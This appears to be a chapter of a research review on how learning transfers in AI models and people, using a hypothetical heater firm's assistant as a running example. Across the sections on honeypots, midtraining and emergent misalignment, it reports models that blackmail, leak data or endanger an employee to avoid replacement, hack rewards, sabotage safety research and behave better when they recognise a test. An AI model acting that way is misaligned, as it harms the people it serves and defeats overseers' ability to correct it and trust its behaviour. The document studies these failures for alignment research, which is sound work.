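In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) separated surface from structure by varying the topic of mathematical problems independently of the solution method. They had an AI model write 2,000 problems, half in probability and half in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements). In each topic, half the solutions used an invariant and half used double counting.

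An invariant is something that stays the same whatever moves are made. If nine lamps are lit and every move flips exactly two switches, the number of lit lamps stays odd, so nobody can turn them all off. Double counting means counting the same collection in two ways. If ten people each shake hands with three others, counting by person gives 30, but this counts each handshake twice, so there were 15 handshakes.

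This produced four groups of 500 problems. The researchers trained separate copies of a model, each on 450 worked solutions from one group. They then tested each copy on groups it had not trained on, so every group served as a target.

| Target | Same-method training | Same-topic training | Advantage of same method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, invariant | Combinatorics, invariant | Probability, double counting | 12.0 |
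| Probability, double counting | Combinatorics, double counting | Probability, invariant | 5.6 |
| Combinatorics, invariant | Probability, invariant | Combinatorics, double counting | 19.5 |
| Combinatorics, double counting | Probability, double counting | Combinatorics, invariant | 6.2 |

The figures are averages over five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each trained three times. Same-method training had an overall advantage of 10.8 percentage points. A second set of 800 problems paired both number theory and geometry with each of two other methods. These were counting the cases that do not qualify and subtracting them from the total, and the pigeonhole principle, by which two of any 13 people must share a birth month. The advantage on this set was 14.3 points. Same-method training did better in all 40 comparisons, each of which tested one model on one target.

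Rotating the target keeps the average from being skewed if one group simply contained better examples. In the second set, same-method training had an average advantage of about 25 points on pigeonhole targets but only about 4 on the others. If the pigeonhole examples were better training material for any target by about 10 points, they would add 10 points to the advantage on pigeonhole targets, where they were the same-method training, and subtract 10 on the others, where they were the same-topic training. These effects would cancel, so the average advantage would still be about 14 points.

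Same-topic problems resembled the targets more than same-method problems did. Goudarzi and colleagues measured this with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are closer together when the texts are more alike. In the second set, the nearest same-topic problem had an average similarity to the target of 0.727, compared with 0.544 for the nearest same-method problem. The gap was smaller in the first set, at 0.739 compared with 0.705.

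Extra same-topic examples also added little. Increasing the training examples from 150 to 450 raised the average gain from same-method training from 9.7 to 13.3 points, while the gain from same-topic training stayed at about 2. Same-topic training lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, the only model that could already solve many of the problems, by 6.3 points in the first set and 11.7 in the second. The other four models started at 4 per cent or less in the first set, so part of their improvement may have come from learning how to set out an answer. But both kinds of training could teach that, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

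These results are strong evidence against measuring transfer distance in mathematics by topic or wording. They are weaker evidence against Thorndike's theory that transfer depends on shared elements, because solutions that share a method also share steps, which Singley and Anderson would have listed as common production rules. The similarity scores also covered only the problem statements, but the models trained on worked solutions, which may resemble each other more when the method is the same.

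In the Generalization Spectrum, by contrast, imitating reference solutions did not help a model solve different problems from the same family of methods. That model trained on 64 varied problems, whereas each copy here trained on 450 examples of one method. A model may need many examples of a method before it can apply it to new problems, though the two studies also used different models and subjects.

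### Matching new objects by purpose

Likeness can also depend on what a person is trying to do. *GIFT*, by Amin, Dennler and Bobu, gives the example of someone who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. From such demonstrations, the robot learns a *reward function*, a formula that scores its possible movements. It then has to pack from a table of unfamiliar objects. A dish scrubber looks most like the paintbrush, and a toothbrush has the most similar name. Modelling clay resembles the paintbrush in neither way, but it belongs in the bag because the person is packing for an art class.

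GIFT works in three steps:

1. A language model compares what the person demonstrated with movements the person did not choose, and writes down the likely intention, such as "pack art supplies".
2. When new objects appear, a language model decides which of them serve that intention. It matches the clay to the paintbrush and marks the toothbrush as irrelevant.
3. The robot applies its original reward function as if the clay were a paintbrush, with no further training.

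Amin and colleagues tested whether the resulting scores could predict which of two movements a person would prefer, using more than 50 unfamiliar objects. GIFT beat the next best method by 7 per cent on two simple tasks and by 20 per cent on two harder ones, packing a backpack and putting things in a drawer. The methods it beat included the same language model without the inferred intention, so knowing the intention improved its predictions beyond what the model could guess from the objects.

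If the intention had been "set aside painting supplies", the clay would no longer have matched. The distance between clay and a paintbrush therefore depends on the intention, and two raters who assumed different intentions could disagree about it without either being wrong.

Amin and colleagues also show how one could use such a measure to bound error. Let K, from 0 to 1, be how alike two situations are under the intention, and suppose their rewards never differ by more than L × (1 − K). The error over a movement is then at most L times the sum of (1 − K) over its steps. With L = 2 and K = 0.95 at each of 20 steps, the bound is 2 × 20 × 0.05 = 2. But the bound assumes that a small difference in purpose makes only a small difference in reward, and the experiments used all-or-nothing matches.

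A separate model supplied the principle when it was needed, much as Gick and Holyoak gave their students a hint, so the robot did not learn the principle itself. The model's version of the intention could also be too broad or too narrow, and GIFT had no way to abstain when uncertainty was high. For the heater firm, comparing the chat transcripts with evasive replies would not show whether the intention was to warn people or to please customers, since evasive replies do neither.

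### Examples with and without reasons

The most direct evidence on conduct comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from committing blackmail and similar misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different datasets, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), and tested them again.

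| Training data | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about ethics | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, increased to 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without the final rewriting of answers | 19% |

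In the first set of training scenarios, which closely resembled the tests, the AI always refused to do wrong. Training a model to imitate these refusals removed only about a third of its misconduct. The researchers then gave the model that wrote the responses extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and opposed to deception, and deleted these instructions before training. The new responses showed the same good behaviour but more often explained it in terms of ethics and values. Training on them brought the misconduct rate down to 3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the first set. The explanations are the most likely reason for this difference, since the actions were right in both sets, although the responses may have differed in other ways too.

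The advice data looked much less like the tests, because the AI had no goal to protect and only had to answer. Training on it still worked as well as training on the test-like data, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. The model trained on the advice data also did best overall in a broader automated audit of misconduct, ahead of the models trained on either amount of test-like data.

The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the risk of training on examples too close to the test. Its training included scenarios like the honeypots, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include honeypot-like scenarios.

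The last row of the table complicates this account, because it shows that discussing ethical dilemmas was not enough. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted an answer, reviewed it against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should act and why) and rewrote it. Without the review and rewriting, misconduct was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no added training. The rewriting could have improved the reasons, the recommendations or both, and the experiment does not separate them. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, made no clear difference.

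Surface features also mattered. In a separate RL experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to chats containing harmful requests. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the model improved somewhat faster on the honeypots, where agents do use tools. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the data, but the tools may also have helped the model connect its training with agent work. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, even though the same principles applied.

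### Documents that explain the examples

A developer can also teach the reasons before the examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) starts from a *model spec*, a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. During midtraining, the model trains on documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. It is then fine-tuned on example conversations.

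The first experiment used preferences about cheese. The example conversations favoured cream cheese over Brie, which could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things or just a taste in cheese. One copy of Llama 3.1-8B first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another trained on documents that explained them by American values. Both then trained on the same conversations. The first copy then favoured cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

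Li and colleagues then tested agents that found out, while handling a company's email, that they might be replaced. The agents could try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The documents explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model should distrust its own arguments that the end justifies the means. Each example conversation was a single question and answer, without tools.

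| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor example conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. This fits evidence that people learn abstract rules best when they also see examples.

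In a further experiment, Li and colleagues compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third broke them into many subrules and was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training data for each spec. Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone.

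The explanations had a clearer advantage against one kind of bad reasoning, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this reasoning fell from 20 per cent with the bare rules to 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. In Qwen3, the corresponding rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. An assistant with only a rule against disclosing confidential information might use it as an excuse to leave out the thermostat. If the result applies to other rules, an assistant that had learned why the rule exists would be less likely to do this.

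### When examples contradict the explanation

Real training data contains mistakes, and a few may be enough to undo the effect of the documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A model could choose the cheapest crew, or it could follow a charter that first checks a crew's qualifications and then favours the crew with the fewest voyages that year. The researchers first trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules led to the same choice.

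When the charter and the cheapest-crew rule later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this to 13 per cent. When the documents instead favoured the cheapest crew, conflicting examples that favoured the charter cut the model's choices of the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 per cent.

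Bayes' theorem makes the size of the effect less surprising, because the 164 conflicting examples were the only fine-tuning data that favoured one rule over the other. For the heater firm, a few evasive chats could therefore matter far more than their share of the transcripts suggests.

After the conflicting examples, the model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who asked it about its principles would have noticed nothing wrong. In a separate RL experiment, another model often discussed the charter in its written reasoning, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

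They also repeated the email-agent tests on Qwen2.5, where the documents offered limited protection. With no conflicting examples, misconduct was 6 per cent after training on documents and conversations, and 44 per cent after training on conversations alone. When 2 per cent of the conversations showed bad conduct, the rates rose to 31 and 65 per cent respectively. When 20 per cent did, misconduct reached 67 per cent even with the documents, about the same as in the model without any of this training.

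In another test, fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven deciding rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 per cent of the time if it had read about them in the documents, compared with 19 per cent if it had not. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The benefit shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying those two rules. Models trained on an invented programming language also became worse, over the course of fine-tuning, at following language rules that only the documents had covered.

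The experiment is a weaker test of understanding than it seems, because many of the charter's rules are conventions that nobody could work out from a general principle. Judd's boys could use refraction to infer which way to correct their aim, but a dispatcher who understands fairness still has to be told that a crew's registry rank settles ties. The experiment shows that models often fail to apply rules they have only read about, which is a serious problem for developers. It doesn't show that models fail to apply reasons they understand.

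### Understood principles or better data

The quality of the training data could explain much of this evidence more simply. Carefully rewritten answers may be clearer and more consistent than first drafts, and a model might learn more from them for that reason, whatever principles they contain. Kutasov and colleagues stress the quality and diversity of their data. The large effect of rewriting the advice fits this explanation as well as it fits the view that models learn principles.

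Quality alone cannot explain the cheese experiment. The conversations were identical, and the two models moved towards different values according to the reasons they had read. However, documents that praise American culture could make a model more pro-American without affecting how it interprets a preference for cream cheese. The test is whether the documents and the conversations together do more than the sum of their separate effects:

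interaction = both − conversations only − documents only + neither.

Suppose a model takes the pro-American side 50 per cent of the time with neither the documents nor the conversations, 52 per cent with only the conversations, 60 per cent with only the documents and 70 per cent with both. The interaction is 70 − 52 − 60 + 50 = 8 points. A positive interaction suggests that the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations.

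Baines and colleagues calculated this for both values in six models. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In their Llama model, the interaction was 16 points for American values but slightly negative for affordability, and in Mistral's Nemo it was 20 points for affordability and about zero for American values. They had only one training run per condition and had to reconstruct some of the original materials. The effect Li and colleagues reported seems to exist, but a developer could not rely on it appearing in a new model.

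The heater firm could run a sharper test by training two versions of the assistant on transcripts with the same disclosures but different reasons. In one set, the assistant would explain that people need to know about dangers to protect themselves. In the other, equally long and well written, it would explain that openness protects the firm's reputation. These reasons favour different actions when reporting the thermostat would trigger a damaging recall. If only the quality of the writing mattered, both versions should report it equally often. If the first version reported it more often, the content of the reasons must have made a difference, though the firm would still need to check that the assistant had not just learned to repeat phrases about safety.

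### Recognised tests and conduct elsewhere

A low rate of misconduct is hard to interpret if a model can recognise that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised them, and that it was much better at recognising tests than earlier models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic researchers responded by altering the model's internal activity to suppress that awareness during a pre-release audit. Training on scenarios like the tests could make the problem worse, because a model might learn to recognise tests as well as how to behave in them.

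This objection applies less to advice data, because it does not resemble the honeypots. The models in most of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have seen it in pre-training. They might still have recognised the scenario as artificial.

The advantage of teaching reasons may also shrink with more training. When Li and colleagues increased the example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, conversations with written reasoning eventually did about as well for Qwen3-32B as documents and conversations combined. Both brought misconduct close to zero, so the test could no longer show a difference. At smaller scales, adding the documents let the same model reach a similar result with about a tenth as many of these conversations. That matters most where good examples are scarce, as they would be for faults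 nobody has seen before.

Evidence on whether the benefit survives later training is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through RL aimed at harmlessness, but the effects OpenAI saw in situations similar to its training documents tended to disappear after reasoning training. The two teams used different documents, models and forms of RL, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

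Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had by then used the methods described by Kutasov and colleagues on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so this judgement presumably applies to models that had learned from reasons as well as examples.

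The two accounts are compatible, because a method can be much better than its alternatives on three honeypots and still leave large gaps elsewhere. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As that ability grows, the principles a model cites in its written reasoning become weaker evidence of why it acted.

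## Is good conduct one general trait or many separate habits?

Whether good conduct is one general trait or many separate habits may explain why alignment training carries over to some situations and not others. If honesty is a general trait, the heater firm can strengthen it in customer chats and expect more honest reports to the regulator. Otherwise, the firm has to train and test honesty separately for each job. Psychologists tried to settle the same question about children in the 1920s.

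### Tempting 10,865 schoolchildren

For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May tested 10,865 American pupils for about four hours each. They gave the children chances to cheat, lie or steal when it seemed that no one would find out, according to Fairchild's (2006) history of the project. The tests included 22 opportunities to cheat in classwork, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in work done at home.

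In one classroom test, pupils chose the meanings of words. The researchers secretly copied the papers and handed them back with an answer key for pupils to mark their own work. They then compared the papers with the copies to see who had changed their answers. In another test, children had to solve a puzzle with their eyes closed. The chance of succeeding three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096. To test for stealing, the researchers gave each child a box of puzzles that also contained a dime, and noted which boxes came back without it.

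In Hartshorne and May's tests of moral conduct, children who cheated in one setting were only slightly more likely to cheat in another. The correlation between any two tests averaged about 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not a unified trait and that conduct depends mostly on the situation, which they called the "doctrine of specificity". Knowing right from wrong was only weakly related to what an individual child did. Children in organisations that claimed to teach honesty cheated about as much as other children.

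This looked like Thorndike's theory applied to morals. Thorndike directed the research division where Hartshorne and May worked, and May argued in 1928 that habits transfer only to situations with elements in common. But the doctrine also allowed a role for understanding. According to Hartshorne and May, a child's conduct depended on the situation, on what the child had learned in similar situations, and on the child's awareness of what the behaviour implied, a factor Judd could have accepted.

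### Averaging over many tests

Roger Burton reanalysed the most reliable of these tests in *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963). He found a single component that accounted for 35 to 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and concluded that children differ in a general tendency to be honest, though the situation still matters a great deal. He also suggested that honesty generalises between situations that are physically alike and between situations that a child puts under the same label, such as "cheating".

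Other critics blamed the low correlations on the use of single tests. A child might cheat on one test because of a bad morning, or stay honest on another because a neighbour was watching. Such accidents tend to cancel out over many tests. Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that people's feelings and behaviour on one day were a poor guide to those on another, but averages over about two weeks were much more consistent. In 1983, Philippe Rushton and colleagues pointed out that the same was true of Hartshorne and May's data. The original tests of cheating by copying, taken together, correlated at 0.52 with the other tests of classroom cheating.

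The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of this effect. If any two tests have a correlation of r, the average of k tests and the average of k other tests of the same kind have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.20 and k = 10, this is 2/2.8, or 0.71. Single tests can therefore correlate weakly even when their averages correlate strongly. But averaging helps much less in predicting one new test. The correlation between that test and the average of k others is r/√((1 + (k − 1)r)/k).

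| Tests averaged | Correlation with an average of as many other tests | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Rushton and Hartshorne and May could therefore both be right about the same children. With enough tests, a psychologist could rank the children reliably by overall honesty and still be unable to predict with much confidence who would take the dime. The paper *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* describes a similar resolution for personality in general, in which traits predict long-run trends well but behaviour at a given moment poorly. The heater firm is concerned with a single report, and an excellent average over twenty other jobs would tell it little about that one.

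Averaging over days also doesn't show whether conduct is consistent across different situations. A 1982 study by Walter Mischel and Philip Peake, described in Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology*, found that friendliness and conscientiousness were stable when similar situations recurred, but not very consistent across different kinds of situation. Philosophers have used the same distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), the sceptics Gilbert Harman and John Doris accept "local" traits, such as temperance when eating at home, but doubt that most people have general virtues.

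One of their main examples is a 1969 experiment in which people heard a crash and a woman's screams from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting beside a stranger who did nothing. On Barnett and Ceci's scale, the two situations would differ only by a small step in social context.

The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver replied that fear of embarrassment explains such results. If so, people who seem inconsistent in their compassion may be consistent in avoiding embarrassment. Likewise, an assistant that is honest with customers but not with the regulator may in both cases be trying to please whoever gives it instructions. A low correlation between tests of honesty can therefore mean either that there is no general trait or that testers have been looking for the wrong one.

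### Why a correlation is not transfer

None of these correlations shows that honesty learned in one setting carried over to another. Suppose three children score 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 for honesty in class, and 3, 6 and 9 for honesty in games. The correlation is perfect. A lesson then raises each class score by 2 but doesn't change the game scores. The correlation is still perfect, even though the improvement in class did not transfer to games.

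Suppose instead that the game scores are 6, 3 and 6, so their correlation with the class scores is zero. If the lesson raises every score in both settings by 2, it has transferred completely, but the correlation is still zero. Correlations show whether the same individuals rank high in both settings. To find transfer, researchers have to change what individuals learn in one setting and look for an effect in the other.

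The same children could be honest in class and in games because of their upbringing, even if their parents taught them about each separately. Similarly, a developer's newer AI models usually get better training of many kinds at once, so their scores on two tests can rise together even if the training for each test has no effect on the other score.

### Correlations between alignment tests

OpenAI researchers have run a study similar to Hartshorne and May's, with models in place of children. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 tests covering matters such as deception, factual accuracy, flattery and *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

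The average correlation between tests was 0.107, about half of what Hartshorne and May found in children. The correlation is weak but probably not due to chance, since randomly shuffling the scores nearly always gave an average between −0.019 and 0.029. Some tests of the same failing were strongly correlated, but two tests of reward hacking were not.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also looked for a principal component, the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for 28.2 per cent of the variation, but with so few models, even the shuffled scores gave 15.3 to 20.8 per cent. A component can also be large because a few groups of tests are closely related, even if most pairs of tests are only weakly related.

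A more useful result for developers is that when the researchers left a test out, the component predicted it with an average correlation of 0.288. The formula behind the last column of the table gives almost the same figure, 0.29, for 32 tests with an average correlation of 0.107 between them. So the models seem to differ in something general, but it is a poor guide to how a model will do on any one test.

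Competence explains part of the correlation between the tests. When the researchers controlled for scores in science, mathematics and programming, the average correlation fell to 0.063, though the first component still accounted for 28.8 per cent of the variance. All 13 models also came from one company and probably shared much of their training.

### Rewarding good conduct

Jagadeesh and colleagues then changed the training, which is necessary to show transfer. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model invent difficult conversations that called for these traits, set in 12 fields such as medicine, law and engineering. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter within 50 minutes, which would mean updating the robots' software while most of them are working. A good answer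 explores safer ways to brighten the lights and states the remaining risk honestly.

One model was trained with RL on data that was 5 per cent these conversations, with rewards for showing the traits, and 95 per cent OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model had the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone. For a third model, the 5 per cent consisted only of conversations about health.

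| Model | Tests | Improved | Average change over all the tests (points) | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 fields | 53 outside tests | 44 | +9.1 | 3 |
| Health only | 19 non-health tests | 17 | +11.3 | 1 |

The second row is the stronger evidence of far transfer. After training on conversations about health, the model was less likely to cheat on programming tasks that had no honest solution, with its score for avoiding cheating rising from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning also rose, from 0.595 to 0.663. Transfer also worked in the opposite direction, since a model trained on every field except health and science improved on tests of health and mental health.

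The rewards mattered more than the conversations. Rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven of ten representative tests. When the researchers used the same conversations about ethical difficulties but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten.

The improvements were uneven. Only 30 of the 53 were statistically significant, and the paper's discussion does not explain the three significant declines. The average gain was 3.6 points on the 16 tests that used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may have behaved better when it recognised a test, or the real cases may have left less room for improvement.

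The trained model also refused more often, on 23.9 per cent of the alignment tests compared with 13.2 per cent for the comparison model. In everyday chats, the refusal rate rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 tests measured the trained traits directly. On the other 13, the average gain was 0.06, and on tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning it was about zero.

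Refusing can be the right response to a harmful request, so leaving out refusals may hide some real improvement. For the heater firm, though, the difference matters because an agent that refuses to write a misleading report has not deceived the regulator, but the regulator still doesn't know about the thermostat.

Greater competence may also explain some of the gains. The trained model did better than the comparison model on graduate-level science questions (76.2 compared with 71.5 per cent) and on a software engineering test (30.5 compared with 23.4). These higher scores make it harder to attribute every improvement in conduct to better values.

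Deciding what counts as far transfer is also a long-standing problem. A test of cheating at programming looks nothing like a conversation about medicines, but both call for truthfulness, which was one of the trained traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that many of their tests may depend on the same underlying tendencies as their training. They regard this as part of their hypothesis as well as a weakness, which is reasonable as long as someone can say in advance which tests depend on which tendency. The three declines suggest that nobody can do this reliably yet.

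### When bad conduct spreads

Broad effects from narrow training first attracted attention because they were harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code, without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

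In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. The assistant's code was just as insecure, but the misconduct elsewhere disappeared. This is hard to explain by counting shared elements, because the model practised the same programming in both versions. The versions differed in whether writing the code betrayed the user.

Later work found similar effects from other kinds of training. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced them by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found them in reinforcement learning, using a model that had been given information about reward hacking. As the model learned to exploit flaws in its programming tasks, it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training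 that such exploits were acceptable largely prevented this other misbehaviour, much as stating a teaching purpose had in Betley's experiment.

Training on good conduct may offer some protection against later harmful training. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, after one of them had been through RL that rewarded the beneficial traits. That model's score fell by an average of 0.26 on two health tests, compared with 0.33 for the other. On three broader tests of conduct, the average falls were 0.10 and 0.36. The fine-tuning therefore made both models worse on health, but had much less effect on the broader conduct of the model trained on the traits. The other model had no RL, so the protection might have come from RL in general and not from the traits.

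### Spreading a habit or choosing a character

Many researchers explain these results with *personas*. During pre-training, a model learns to predict text written by all sorts of people, so it has to learn how different characters speak and act. Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argued in 2026 that later training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. Code with hidden security flaws is evidence of a malicious or careless author, so training on it makes the model act more like such an author in other tasks too.

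A calculation shows why a few examples might be enough. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant is conscientious rather than malicious, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to slip in a security hole. One example of an unrequested hole changes the odds to 99 to 10, and three change them to 99 to 1,000. If the user asked for the hole, both characters would provide it and the odds would stay at 99 to 1. A real network does not learn this neatly, but the calculation fits both of Betley's results.

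Evidence from inside models supports the explanation. Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to toxic characters, and strengthening these patterns made a model misbehave across many tasks. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good conduct. Tom Dupré la Tour, also at OpenAI, found that training on bad advice weakened patterns associated with a helpful assistant, and that strengthening them again improved the model's behaviour. Such quick reversals would be surprising if the model had to unlearn hundreds of separate bad habits.

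If this is right, the model already knew how an honest doctor or an honest programmer behaves, and training on health conversations affected which character it acted like. Much of the apparent far transfer would then not be transfer in the sense that Thorndike and Judd argued about. This would also help explain why a few weeks of working-memory exercises do so little for people's reasoning, while 5 per cent of a model's RL data can change its conduct so widely. The exercises have to build an ability, whereas the RL may only have to bring out a character the model has already learned.

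The distinction is not absolute, because training that makes a model more likely to adopt a character also changes how it acts in situations it never trained on, which meets the usual definition of transfer. A follower of Thorndike could call the character a shared element, and a follower of Judd could call it an understood principle. But neither would have predicted from the content of the training examples that training on insecure code makes a model hostile, while training on the same code written for a class does not.

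The persona explanation doesn't make good conduct a single trait either. Betley's model gave no misaligned answer to about 80 per cent of the selected questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that ordinary safety training in chat made their misaligned model behave well in chat, but it kept misbehaving in agent tasks. People's conduct also varies with the setting. Hartshorne and May wrote that many boys have one vocabulary for Sunday school, another for the dinner table and a third for the alley. A model that has learned its characters from human writing will have been trained on many examples of people who are kind to customers but evasive with officials.

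Training on the heater firm's chats could therefore select a character for the model without making its reports honest. A conscientious engineer and a loyal employee would both tell a worried customer to unplug the heater, but the employee might write a misleading report to spare the firm a recall.

The firm could also run the test with two characters instead of two sets of reasons, by adding incidental remarks that suggest the engineer in one set of chats and the employee in the other. The filing job is equally far from both sets by any ordinary measure of subject, format or task. If one copy reported the thermostat and the other left it out, the firm would have to consider what sort of person its examples suggest, as well as how closely they resemble the new job.

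## How far do findings about human learners apply to AI models?

The heater firm might read the research on people and conclude that honesty learned in chats will probably not carry over to its safety reports. The firm would be reasoning by analogy from three similarities. People and models both learn from examples, both often fail to notice when something they have learned applies, and researchers test both after limited training. If these similarities explain why people transfer so little of what they learn, models should have similar limits.

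### Learning from examples

Thalmann and Schulz (2025) describe three ways in which people generalise: by applying a simple rule, by comparing a new case with remembered ones, and by applying an abstract pattern to unfamiliar items. They conclude that AI systems use all three, which supports the first premise. But people and AI systems differ in what they pick out from examples.

People look for a few features that seem relevant, and they prefer simple rules even when these fit badly. In a 2014 experiment, people and rats learned two categorization tasks, one with a simple rule and one that required combining two features. Both species learned both tasks equally well. On new items, the rats did about as well as before, but people did much worse when they had to combine features. Some limits on human transfer therefore come from human habits, and a different kind of learner might not share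 them.

AI systems can track many features at once, which helps them find patterns that people miss. It can also mislead them, as when an image classifier recognises cows by the green background. Thalmann and Schulz think people find it harder than AI systems to stop relying on a feature that no longer matters. That advantage isn't guaranteed, since Brown and Young's maze agents kept favouring colours and shapes from their first stage of training.

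At least one finding about people has a close parallel in models. *Transfer Learning in Humans* describes a meta-analysis of 2,183 people learning to program or use software. Some trainers encouraged mistakes and asked learners to reflect on them, while others taught learners to avoid mistakes. Learners who were encouraged to make mistakes did better by 0.44 standard deviations overall, and by 0.80 on tasks where they had to adapt what they had learned. RL also lets a model learn from its own failed attempts, and in the Generalization Spectrum it transferred better than imitating reference solutions. But people benefited only when they could clearly see that they had made an error, and an assistant that leaves the thermostat out of a report may get no sign that it made one.

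### What "far" means after pre-training

The premise about limited training is the weakest of the three. A typical working-memory course lasts a few weeks, whereas a language model has learned from text on most subjects before fine-tuning begins. A defender of the comparison with humans can reply that a student who reads the fortress story has also been learning for about twenty years, so fine-tuning is like a short course taken after long experience.

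That is a fair reply, but the two kinds of experience differ in content. Few students have seen a product-safety filing, whereas the web contains recall notices, regulators' guidance and news reports about firms that hid faults. The filing job may therefore be nearer to the pre-training data than to the firm's chats. The web documents would help the assistant write a competent report, but they include examples of both candour and concealment. If the persona explanation is right, fine-tuning may affect which the assistant imitates.

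Fine-tuning may also bring out an ability that the model already had. Suppose the model writes an acceptable report in 5 per cent of attempts before fine-tuning on chats and in 75 per cent afterwards. Suppose also that the original model succeeds in 70 per cent of attempts when its prompt includes a sample report. Then up to 65 points of the 70-point gain could reflect an existing ability rather than far transfer. This is an upper estimate because the sample might also have taught the model something. Without such a comparison, the firm could mistake an existing skill for far transfer.

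### Copies, forgetting and attention

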